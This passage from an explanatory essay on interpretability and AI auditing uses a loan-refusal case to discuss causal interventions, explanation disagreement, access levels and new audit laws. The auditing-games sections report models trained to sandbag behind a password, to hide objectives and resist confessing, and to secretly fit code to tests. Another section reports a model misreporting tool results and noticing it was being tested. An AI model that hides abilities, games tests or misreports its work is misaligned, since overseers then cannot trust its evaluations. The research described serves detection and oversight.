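| Output | Cell B plus Cell C | 1,800 | 900 |

A decoder fitted to Cell A would recover the combined mortgage and car repayments exactly for every applicant. But no other part of the network uses Cell A, so an auditor could set it to zero or a million and the first applicant's total would stay at 1,800. A trace reporting that the network "added the mortgage to the car loan, then added the card" would describe a step that never happened, even though Cell A does hold the combined repayments.

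### Swapping states between two applicants

An *interchange intervention* can expose a false step in a trace. The auditor first writes the algorithm the network supposedly follows as a small program. She then runs the network on one input, saves a state, inserts it into a run on another input, and lets the rest of the computation continue. She makes the same swap in the program. If the trace is right, the program and the network should give the same answer.

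Suppose she tests the claim that the network adds the mortgage and the car loan first. In the program, she replaces the first applicant's subtotal of 1,500 with the second applicant's 800. Adding the first applicant's card repayment of 300 gives 1,100. When she makes the same replacement in Cell A of the network, the output stays at 1,800, so the claim fails. She then tries a program that adds the car loan and the card repayment first. She replaces that subtotal with the second applicant's 300, and adding the first applicant's mortgage payment of 1,100 gives 1,400. The network also gives 1,400 when she makes the same replacement in Cell C.

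One match could be luck, so she would repeat the swap with many pairs of applicants. If the program and the network agree on every possible swap, the program is a *causal abstraction* of the network: each variable in the program corresponds to a separate part of the network, and changing the variable has the same effect as changing the part. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) extend the theory to variables spread over overlapping sets of neurons, which is how superposition would store them. They also show that most ways of intervening on a network can be written as tests of whether a simpler causal model abstracts it.

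Perfect agreement is rare in trained models, so researchers usually report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps on which the program and the network agree. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as a graded measure of faithfulness. Under the 2023 theory, any such score depends on which swaps the tester includes and how often. A lender could exploit this by testing only pairs of applicants with similar debts. Those swaps would seldom change the answer, so even a wrong program would score well. The 2021 study avoided this problem by reporting success rates for swaps that should change the output.

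That study also compared swaps with decoders in BERT, an older language model that the researchers trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model reached 88% accuracy on a hard test. Decoders found the logical relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location examined, but swaps showed that the relation affected the answer at only a few of them. Even there, the logical program matched the model on only part of the sample.

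### Necessary causes and sufficient causes

A state is *necessary* for a refusal if removing it would have led to an approval, and *sufficient* if adding it to an application that the model would otherwise approve leads to a refusal. The scorecard shows how much these two properties can differ. Without the two penalties, the applicant's score would be 675.

| Penalties applied | Score | Result with a cutoff of 620 | Result with a cutoff of 650 |
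|---|---|---|---|
| Debt and late payments | 605 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Debt only | 635 | Approve | Refuse |
| Late payments only | 645 | Approve | Refuse |
| Neither | 675 | Approve | Approve |

With the lender's actual cutoff of 620, each penalty is necessary for the refusal but neither is sufficient. With a cutoff of 650, either penalty is sufficient, so an auditor who removed one at a time would see a refusal both times and might conclude that neither mattered. Neural networks can contain similar backups, so an auditor needs to test for both necessity and sufficiency.

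*Ablation*, the usual test of necessity, removes a state and checks whether the answer changes. The crudest version sets the state to zero, which may put the network in a condition that never occurs in ordinary use. The answer might then change more because the network is damaged than because it has lost information about debt.

A more careful version, used in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), erases whatever a decoder can read about a single property and measures the effect on the model's main task. Suppose a decoder reads the postcode area along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and an applicant's activations are (2, 1). The reading is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1, or 2. Subtracting the reading times the direction leaves (0.8, −0.6), where the reading is 0. Doing this for every applicant makes all the decoder's readings 0.

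*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this research, points out that the method assumes someone can decode the property and remove it cleanly. Neither is certain for a postcode. Income differs between neighbourhoods, so erasing the postcode direction could also erase some of what the model represents about income. The answer might then change even if the model had never used the postcode.

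*Activation patching* copies a state from one run into another, usually between two prompts that differ in one respect. It can test sufficiency or necessity, depending on the direction of the copy. Suppose the auditor prepares a second version of the application with a debt ratio of 25%. In the original run, "refuse" leads "approve" by 1.4. In the second, the lead is −1.0, so the model approves. She copies the heavy-debt state from the original into the second run, and the lead rises to 0.8. Copying the state closed 1.8 of the 2.4-point gap between the runs, or 75%, and was enough to produce a refusal.

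She then does the reverse, copying the low-debt state into the original run. If the lead falls only from 1.4 to 0.3, the model still refuses. The state was sufficient for the refusal but not necessary, perhaps because the model also stores the debt ratio elsewhere. A trace that reported only the first result would be accurate but would mislead the applicant about what to change.

Patching scores also depend on how the auditor sets up the test. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the choice of second prompt can produce spurious effects, and that measuring probabilities instead of logits can change which parts of the model appear most important. They add that high scores for individual parts don't validate a whole *circuit*, the set of components and connections that researchers believe produces a behaviour. Researchers test whether a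 circuit is sufficient by running it with the rest of the network removed, and whether each part is necessary by removing one at a time and checking whether the circuit then matches the full model less closely.

### What a decoder reads in a current model

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the features a decoder relies on most are also the ones the model uses. The experiment used a published decoder that predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true. The researchers instructed Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with nine billion weights, to answer factual questions deceptively, then applied the decoder to it.

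In one experiment, researchers ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder in two ways, first by how strongly the decoder responds to each feature, and then by how far a small change in the feature would move the gap between the model's logits for "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. The researchers then removed groups of features to see how many of the model's answers changed. Removing features that both rankings favoured changed 13% of answers when the group had 16 features and 27% when it had 54. Removing features that only the decoder ranking favoured changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

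The three groups kept the same order when the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested on the other half, but the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. Even the largest effect left 73% of answers unchanged, so those features were not necessary for most answers. The study covers one decoder and one model, but it gives an auditor a good reason not to accept a list of features just because a decoder for "heavy debt" weights them highly.

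### Many correct explanations of one network

More than one explanation can pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could try every circuit. One network computed XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A lender might use XOR to flag files in which either the payslip or the bank statement shows a salary, but not both. A network could compute this by checking that at least one document shows a salary and ruling out files where both do. It could also flag the same files by looking separately for a salary shown only on the payslip and a salary shown only on the bank statement.

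The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues ran each possible circuit by itself and found 85 that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. They then found an average of about 536 consistent ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, or 45,543 in all. Interchange interventions did not identify a single explanation either. With only two candidate algorithms, the researchers found 159 ways to match an algorithm to parts of the network with perfect accuracy, including matches for both algorithms.

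As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations found through circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, so the problem might be smaller in language models, which do many things. But most of the networks tested were toy models, and nobody can enumerate the circuits in a large model. Méloux and colleagues reasonably reply that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale should show why.

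One view is that an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour and let people control it, so it doesn't have to be unique, and two explanations that do this equally well are equally good. For the applicant, this seems right as long as a lower debt ratio would lead to an approval under both. It fails if only one trace shows the postcode affecting the decision. The auditors could use different diagrams of the same refusal without much harm, but they would have to agree on whether the model broke the rule.

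### How often two analysts would file the same statement

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) measures how much an analyst's choices can change a statement made for a regulator. Mahale studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, on a single task, which is to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale used a public software library to find circuits for this task with many combinations of settings. Every setting came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the plan before the main run.

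The seven choices allowed 18,480 combinations. One of the library's seven methods for finding circuits crashed every time, leaving 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the selection rule, so 7,561 combinations produced a claim. Fixed code, not a language model, turned each circuit into a short claim of the kind a provider might file under Annex IV of the AI Act. Each claim gave the layers mainly responsible (early, middle or late) and how widely the work was spread among components.

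To measure disagreement, Mahale calculated the *flip rate*, the probability that two different combinations lead to different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

N is the number of combinations and n_c is the number that lead to statement c. Suppose four analysts trace the loan refusal, and three blame the debt ratio while one blames the late payments. The sum is 3 × 2 + 1 × 0, or 6, and N(N − 1) is 4 × 3, or 12, so F is 0.5. Counting pairs gives the same result, because three of the six pairs of analysts disagree.

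Mahale also proposes that a claim is fit to file only if its most common statement accounts for a minimum share of all the combinations. The lowest minimum in the study is 0.80. When four analysts split three to one, the largest share is 0.75, so the claim about the debt ratio would fail.

For GPT-2 small, the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, at 41.1%, attributed the behaviour to the early layers and spread it across many components. The second most common, at 28.5%, attributed it to a few components in the late layers. A regulator who received both would have two incompatible accounts of the same behaviour in the same model. Even the simplest statement Mahale tested, a version for the person affected with only two possible values, differed in 39.5% of pairs.

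Agreeing on one setting beforehand would not have solved this.

| Choice the analysts agree on | Flip rate that remains |
|---|---|
| How to score a circuit | 59.4% |
| How to remove a component | 70.1% |
| Which method finds the circuit | 70.2% |
| The threshold for including connections | 70.7% |
| How to alter the prompts for comparison | 70.9% |
| The wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| The random seed, which selects the prompts | 73.1% |

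The circuits were different mechanisms, not different descriptions of the same one. The median pair shared 4% of their connections. Given each circuit's overall accuracy, knowing whether one got a particular sentence right barely helped predict whether another did.

#### Controls and limits

Much of the headline flip rate comes from differences in circuit size. The statement describes how widely the work is spread, so analysts who select circuits of different sizes will often file different statements. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.5%. Removing size from the statement as well lowered it only slightly, to 27.1%.

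Those averages combine very different results for large and small circuits. Circuits with 5,000 or more connections always gave the same statement, because they include so much of the model. At every size up to 2,000 connections, the flip rate was between 34% and 58%. A person has some hope of reading only the smaller circuits, so auditors would agree least where a trace would be most useful.

The discovered circuits do carry information about the model. At equal sizes, they had a flip rate of 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. Random circuits looked steadier when all sizes were pooled, but only because large random circuits also produce a single statement.

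The study has one author and tests one small model on one task. Mahale has planned a repeat on a second small model, Pythia-160m, but has not run it. The grid gives every combination equal weight, while real analysts probably cluster around a few popular settings, so two auditors chosen at random might agree more often than they would in the study. One of the four ways to score a circuit produced more than half of the surviving claims, although the plan was for it to produce a quarter. The claims describe how the model does a task in general. Nobody has measured a flip rate for traces of single decisions, such as a loan refusal, and it could be higher or lower.

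### Proposals for shared rules

Two teams reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network, and both papers passed peer review. According to Lan and colleagues, a third paper later found that each was partly right, but that the two results were impossible to compare because the teams used different methods. Lan and colleagues cite this case in their June 2026 call for the field to develop reviewing guidelines. They want a public platform where researchers can post failed replications, criticisms and partial results at any time, and where experts can turn recurring lessons into guidelines. They also want systems that track which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on.

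Their draft guidelines are still general:

- Test explanations on altered inputs and on data that the researchers did not use to build them.
- Use random samples and report the cases that fail.
- Run the method on a random or scrambled model, and check that the explanation falls apart.
- Intervene on the model instead of relying on correlations.

They compare the effort to the reporting standards that biologists adopted for gene-expression experiments, and warn against treating a completed checklist as proof of quality. These guidelines would catch a trace based only on a decoder. They would probably not lead two careful auditors to the same statement, since Mahale's analysts could follow all four guidelines and still choose different settings.

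Mahale's own protocol allows for analysts making different choices. Whoever files a claim must list the settings that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, publish the code that turns a circuit into a statement, and report the largest share. A regulator then does not have to decide which setting is correct. But the lender writes the list, so it could raise its largest share above 0.80 by leaving out settings that gave unfavorable results. A standards body could prevent this by writing the list itself, though it would have to keep the list current.

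### Searching for a planted flaw

Repeatable traces are of little use unless they help auditors find real problems. Researchers test this with *auditing games*, in which one group trains a flaw into a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. The best-known game used the model that Marks and colleagues trained in 2025 to exploit quirks in automatic scoring systems. Three of four human teams found its hidden objective. The fourth team was the only one without access to the weights and training data, so the game does not show how much of the other teams' success came from the internal tools and how much came from reading the training data.

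#### Hidden underperformance

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with partners. *Sandbagging* means hiding an ability during a test. A red team prepared five versions of an open model with 70 billion weights. Two performed badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which the red team added to mislead the auditors.

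After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and accused all three honest ones. They relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, and the odd habits made innocent models look suspicious. Decoders trained to detect deception in the activations did better, correctly flagging one sandbagging model on many tests. But the habits also caused false alarms, and the auditors found the decoders' results hard to trust.

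The auditors then had another 80 person-hours, during which they could also train the models. Training on a single correct worked answer was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance, which exposed the sandbagging model they had missed. But it sometimes improved honest models too, and the auditors finished with two of five right. After learning the answers, the researchers tried more internal methods, including sparse autoencoders, and some looked promising. They don't treat this as evidence that the methods would have worked during the game. They also give no error rates, since they had only one team and ten models over two games.

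The decoys are important for lending because an audit ends in an accusation or a clearance. A method that flagged every lender's model for using postcodes would find every offender, but it would be useless because it would also flag every innocent lender.

#### Fifty-six models with secrets

Human teams are expensive and can play each game only once, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced them with an AI agent. They trained 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring one country's interests or opposing laws on AI, into a model with 70 billion weights. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, giving 56 models.

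The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per run. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right, which is a generous standard.

| Agent's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

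The best tools only sent text to the model and read its replies. Tools that used activations raised success from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9% on the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing. On the targets with stronger training against confessing, those tools reduced success by nearly four percentage points on average. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of target.

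Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. One model opposed AI regulation, and the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder it found the behaviour in 8, because the active features included ones about government and regulation. Two text-only tools found it in 15 runs. Another model secretly wrote code to fit specific tests. The autoencoder gave a strong clue by showing features for competitive programming formats, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the behaviour.

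Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that noisy tools can distract an agent, and that coming up with the right hypothesis is harder than checking one. A stronger agent might use the internal tools better, so these results may understate the tools' value. The models could also be easier to audit than real ones, because training a model to show a narrow behaviour leaves unusually clear traces in its activations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results from such auditing games depend heavily on how researchers trained the flaw in, and that it is unclear whether tools that help in these games also help with problems that arise on their own.

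These tests also need care to run fairly, because an auditor could find a flaw through a leak in the test instead of by skill. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (November 2026) examines the kind of model that hospitals use to predict patients' risks, which is closer to a credit scorecard. The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could send any patient data and see only the resulting scores. The researchers added each flaw inside the tool that returned the scores, and made sure that error messages did not reveal it and that flawed and sound models returned results in the same form.

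#### What the games leave untested

Together, these games give little support for requiring internal access as a way to *discover* unknown flaws. Auditors gained more from better questioning methods, and internal tools sometimes misled them. The loan auditor has an easier job in one respect, because she already suspects the postcode. She can first change the postcode and rerun the application. If the answer changes, she would need the activations mainly to find out how the postcode affected it.

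None of these games required auditors to explain an individual output. To test this, researchers could take a lending model and plant a rule that penalises certain postcodes, but only enough to change the decision on applications near the cutoff. They would give the auditors 100 refusals, 20 of which the rule had caused, and ask them to pick out the 20. Some teams would have traces, and others could only submit altered applications. The second group might do very well by changing each postcode. If they did, researchers would need to test whether traces help with influences that are harder to isolate, such as a neighbourhood that the model infers from an employer's name.

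## What auditors can see, and whether to require more

An auditor can suppress a feature or swap a state only if the model's owner gives her access to the model's internals, and few owners do. A lender that rents its model may not have the weights, and outside organisations that test the vendor's models mostly send prompts and read the replies. A rule that required traces as a condition of use would have to change both what auditors may see and what lenders must file.

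### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, divide access into kinds that allow different tests.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she could do about the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and reads outputs | Change the postcode and run the application again |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities or certain activations | See whether the postcode moves the logits |
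| De facto white-box | Runs any procedure on the model but cannot copy the weights | Suppress the heavy-debt feature or build an attribution graph |
| White-box | Weights, activations and the ability to retrain | The same, on her own machines |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data and the developer's own test results | Check which past loans the model learned from |

Even a little grey-box access would help the loan auditor. With outputs alone, she learns little if the model still refuses after she changes the postcode. If she can also read the logits, she might see the lead of "refuse" fall from 1.4 to 0.9. Any edit to the text moves the logits slightly, so she would compare this drop with the effect of changing something irrelevant, such as a phone number. A much larger shift for the postcode would be evidence that the postcode influenced the model.

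Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests are weak because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks of. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them and leave the underlying flaw in place.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit should have at least black-box access. An auditor can use it before a system harms anyone, and it works on both scorecards and language models. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That is true only if the auditor queries the system customers use and that system behaves the same way when tested.

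### What outside evaluators receive

A test in January 2026 showed how the second condition can fail. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, examined early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic, Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour, but the model remarked so frequently on possibly being in a test that Apollo thought its results were little evidence either way without substantial further experiments.

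*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) summarises the access four leading evaluators typically get from developers. METR tests models' behaviour under confidentiality agreements. Apollo gets supplementary documents as well. FAR.AI, which attacks models' safeguards to find weaknesses, has targeted access to some systems. The UK AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 models and sometimes receives partial internal access. Developers give all of this access voluntarily, and none of the four evaluators routinely publishes reproducible evidence from inside a model.

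Evaluators can also depend on developers for money and computing power. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's office, as cited in *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR still published findings that were awkward for OpenAI. But few organisations could have paid for that work themselves, and a developer that disliked a report could decline to fund further work.

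### What developers examine themselves

Developers have the access that outsiders lack, and some use it before releasing a model. They describe the results in a *system card*, the testing report that accompanies a model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, includes a rare published trace of a particular output. The model sometimes misreported a software tool's result, giving the answer it expected instead of the one the tool had returned. Researchers built an attribution graph for one such case and found that the model had computed its own answer beforehand and reported that.

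In 2025, Anthropic also suppressed internal states in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test, to see whether the model would behave worse. Misbehaviour became somewhat more common in some tests. This method is a sensible response to the problem Apollo met, and it requires access to activations.

In Anthropic's cards and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, the developer chooses what to investigate and publish. An outsider without the weights cannot repeat the experiments, and investigating a few outputs falls far short of tracing every one.

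### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu argue that outside evaluators cannot verify some of what governments now want to know, such as whether a model has hidden objectives. They call this shortfall the *audit gap*. For each law or policy, they estimate the level of access needed to produce the evidence it accepts and the highest level that evaluators routinely get. They rate the law or policy green if evaluators already have enough access, amber if secure arrangements could close the gap, and red if nobody has deployed the necessary access at scale.

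They coded 21 instruments: 17 national or international measures and four others for comparison, including a vetoed California bill and companies' own safety frameworks. They rated three red and 16 amber. Singapore's AI Verify testing scheme was partly green because many of its claims concern properties that an auditor can test from outside, such as bias and robustness. They gave no colour to a non-binding United Nations resolution.

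The colours depend heavily on the researchers' judgement, as they acknowledge. They had to decide what access an evaluator should ordinarily be able to obtain, and they left out one-off arrangements. They checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary legal text, and those four did not include the red row for the AI Act's high-risk rules, which cover credit scoring.

The coding is also inconsistent in places. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for developers of the most powerful models, accepts the developer's own reports as evidence. Seth and Sankarapu code that evidence as requiring only behavioural tests and documents, the same code they give to Article 55 of the AI Act. But they rate Article 55 amber and SB 53 red, because they judged that such evidence could not establish SB 53's claims about catastrophic risk. By their own definition, the colour should depend on the access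 the accepted evidence assumes.

Their scale is also questionable. It ranks documents one step above behavioural tests, but an auditor with every document and no access to the model cannot run any tests. The basic observation that some laws require more than evaluators can check still holds, but these problems make the tally of red and amber a poor measure of the size of the gap.

Seth and Sankarapu make three proposals:

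- Laws should state what behavioural tests can and cannot establish.
- Regulators should set different standards for claims that an auditor can test from outside and claims that a hidden property is absent.
- Evaluators who already get voluntary access should begin collecting evidence from inside models.

In the pilot they describe for the third, a developer makes a testable claim, for example that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. It supports the claim with a decoder that detects such requests in the activations, a patching experiment that identifies the components behind the refusal, and a comparison showing that the mechanism appeared during safety training. An independent body sets minimum scores beforehand. The evaluator then repeats the work inside trusted hardware, with a fixed computing budget of perhaps one day on one high-end chip, and publishes the result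 even if the replication fails.

Seth and Sankarapu estimate that the pilot is feasible now for models of 7 to 70 billion weights, but that patching the largest models inside trusted hardware is not. The pilot would be voluntary, and it concerns a model's general behaviour. They consider behavioural tests sufficient for measuring bias, so their argument would not by itself require a lender to trace a loan refusal to a model's internal representations.

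### What the new audit rules examine

Several American measures from 2026 create a role for outside auditors. They mostly concern companies that train the largest models.

| Measure | Who must have an audit | What the auditor examines |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, every year from 2028 | Compliance with the law's safety rules, and internal controls |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | AI systems and models, when a company volunteers |
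| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register from 2029 | Left to the particular audit |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Whether the company's controls and monitoring work |

Illinois has the first American law to require annual outside audits of AI developers' safety practices, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). The requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10^26 arithmetic operations. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins's *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

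Each of these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether the company has complied. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, printed before final passage, gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for this check, but its audit provisions do not mention weights or activations. An auditor could argue that she needs them if the developer's framework promises internal tests, but would otherwise have little reason to ask.

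The same text requires auditors to describe their methods and what kind of information they reviewed. Casper and colleagues had asked for this because readers cannot interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditor had. The published copy may be redacted, though, so the public might not learn much.

California chose to regulate auditors before requiring audits. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a state registry, due by 1 January 2029, after which auditors must register to sell or conduct covered audits. Registered auditors must meet standards of independence, and the state can remove them for violations. The companion law, SB 813, sets up a voluntary scheme for independent organisations that assess AI systems. According to BSA, a software industry group, an August amendment removed a proposed state commission and provisions for state safety standards, and clarified that developers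 need not undergo an audit. BSA still considered the framework premature, and its complaint has some basis, since California will certify assessors before anyone has agreed on what makes a good assessment.

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. Its outside auditors would assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord does not specify a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

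Transparency Coalition's late-October overview, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, adds only a Virginia study of whether to license AI auditors. So the newest rules cover how companies manage risk, and none requires tracing an output. Neither the Illinois law nor the accord would normally cover a bank's loan model.

### The case for requiring traces

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument against relying on explanations of opaque models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). An explanation produced separately from a model cannot match it perfectly, because an exact match would make the original model unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of applications is wrong about the other 10%, and applicants can't tell which group they are in. Rudin recommends using a model that people can read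 directly.

Rudin's evidence includes a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, in which teams were supposed to build an opaque model of credit risk and then explain it. She and her colleagues instead submitted a model that people could read, and reported that it was about as accurate as the opaque ones. She argues that this is common when the data consists of meaningful facts such as income and debts. If she is right, the lender gives up little by keeping the scorecard.

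Her argument supports traceable models much more than traces of opaque ones. Like the explanation methods she criticised, an attribution graph comes from an imitation of the original model. But its makers can test it with interventions, which those methods mostly did not involve.

Applicants also need a way to contest decisions, and the GDPR gives people that right for most solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. If the refused applicant learns that two late payments counted against her, she can show that one was the bank's mistake. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued in 2017 that a person can contest a decision without anyone examining the model's internals, if the lender tells her what change would have led to approval. Such an explanation works well for errors in her file but, like the one the Court of Justice suggested, it could leave the postcode's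 influence hidden.

The strongest reason to inspect a model's internals is that testing can miss hidden properties. Suppose a model applies an improper rule to one application in 10,000. An auditor who tests 1,000 random applications has about a 10% chance of encountering it, and would need about 30,000 tests to reach 95%. If the model can recognise tests, even 30,000 would not be enough. However, an auditor who suspects a particular rule can search for it directly, and the planted-flaw audits gave little evidence that internal tools help with rules that nobody suspects.

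### Four objections

A traceability rule could make decisions worse. A language model can take account of a letter in which an applicant explains that she paid late because she was in hospital, but a scorecard has no row for that. Language models that researchers train to be easier to read also need much more computing. OpenAI researchers estimated in 2025 that their experimental models of this kind, in which most weights are zero, need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models with the same ability.

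Rudin has a good answer for cases like the loan. A weaker version of her proposal would require companies that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate a readable one is on the same task. A lender would then have to measure the difference before claiming that it needed the language model. The lender could also use the language model to read the letter and pass a single fact, such as "late payments during illness", to a scorecard with a new row for it. The model could still extract the wrong fact, but the applicant could see and dispute it.

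Companies also worry about what a trace would expose. A competitor with a vendor's weights could copy its product. Criminals could use a trace of a model's refusal mechanism to disable that mechanism, a danger Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge in their proposal. Activations need protection too, because a decoder may recover the applicant's private details from them.

The best reply to concerns about secrecy is to give auditors access without letting them make copies. Casper and colleagues point to controlled interfaces, secure rooms and legal agreements, and the Illinois bill allows developers to require on-site review and restrict note-taking. A lender could protect applicants by storing the original application under existing access controls and recomputing the activations only when an auditor needs them. These measures address secrecy better than cost, since someone has to run the secure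 facility and a small lender's auditor may not be able to afford it.

The risk of false assurance is harder to answer. A regulator may treat a neat diagram as proof, even though analysts working on one small model and one task filed different statements 73% of the time. Seth and Sankarapu raise this objection to their own pilot. They reply that agreement among a decoder, a patching experiment and a training comparison would be better evidence than any one alone, and harder for a developer to fake. If the pilot still fails, they want governments to stop asking for claims that nobody can verify.

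That reply seems right for a pilot but inadequate for a mandate. They cite a decoder that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Suppose a company used it on 100,000 responses, of which 100 were deceptive. At the 95% rate, it would catch 95 of them and also flag 999 honest responses, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. A regulator could use those flags to decide where to look, but hardly to clear or condemn a company.

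People can't trace their own decisions either. In a 1970s experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked why. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2018 that critics of algorithms therefore hold machines to a higher standard than people.

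There are two good reasons to require more of models than of human decision-makers. A prejudiced loan officer affects only the files she handles, while one model can apply the same prejudice to every applicant at a bank, or at several banks that rent it. Models are also much easier to test, because an auditor can run the same file twice with only the postcode changed, whereas an officer may remember the first time. The objection to a stricter standard still applies if a rule would replace a tested model with an officer who does worse, so a mandate should require comparing the system with whatever would make the decision instead.

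### How far interpretability will go

The risk of false assurance would shrink if researchers became much better at reading models, but they disagree about whether that will happen. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a target for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He cited mortgage decisions as a case where opacity is a legal obstacle to using AI. In January 2026 he wrote that Anthropic had begun to use these methods to audit new models before release, looking for problems such as deception or different behaviour under test.

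Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in May 2025 that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI. Current methods miss parts of the computation, so failing to find deception doesn't show that it is absent. He still wanted interpretability as one safeguard among several. In December 2025 his team described a "pragmatic" shift away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards simpler methods it could test on practical problems. Seth and Sankarapu think the largest developers other than Anthropic have since moved the same way.

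The results from 2026 support Nanda's position more. The best published graphs trace only about three-fifths of the influence on an output from end to end, on selected prompts, and an AI agent did better with good text-only tools than with tools that read activations. Anthropic's use of graphs before release is progress, but skilled researchers used them to investigate cases that already looked odd. The deadline for Amodei's target is 2027, and one good year of results could change this assessment.

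Even if Anthropic meets the target, the loan auditor's problem would remain, because a method could detect most problems in a model without showing why the model refused a particular applicant.

### Forms a requirement could take

Lawmakers could require much less than a full trace, and different decisions call for different forms of evidence. The people named in the table made the proposals listed there, but the matching of forms of evidence to decisions is an inference from their arguments.

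| Requirement | Who proposes or requires it | Decisions it would suit |
|---|---|---|
| Records only | Ojewale and colleagues; Article 12 of the AI Act | Minor or reversible decisions, and disputes about what an agent did |
| Accurate reasons | Regulation B; the Court of Justice; Wachter and colleagues, in the form of changes that would alter the result | Decisions about a person who can correct the facts or try again |
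| Tested traces | Seth and Sankarapu, as a voluntary pilot | Claims about very capable models that nobody can build in a readable form |
| Traceable design | Rudin | Serious decisions based on a limited set of facts |

A record is enough when a shop's chatbot recommends the wrong kettle, because the customer can return it and a tested trace would cost more than the kettle. Records matter more for an agent that moves money or deletes files, because an investigator first has to establish what happened.

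The loan fits the last row. The decision depends on a few named facts, the lender can build a scorecard from them, and Rudin's results suggest that a scorecard would lose little accuracy. A regulator could require the division of labour described earlier, in which a language model only extracts the facts and a readable program makes the decision.

Some decisions that start from images can also be made traceable. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model with a *concept bottleneck*, a layer that makes predictions pass through concepts with human names, could grade arthritis in knee X-rays about as accurately as an ordinary model. A doctor could read the intermediate findings, such as joint narrowing, correct one and see the grade change. The method depends on doctors knowing which findings matter and labelling enough X-rays with them.

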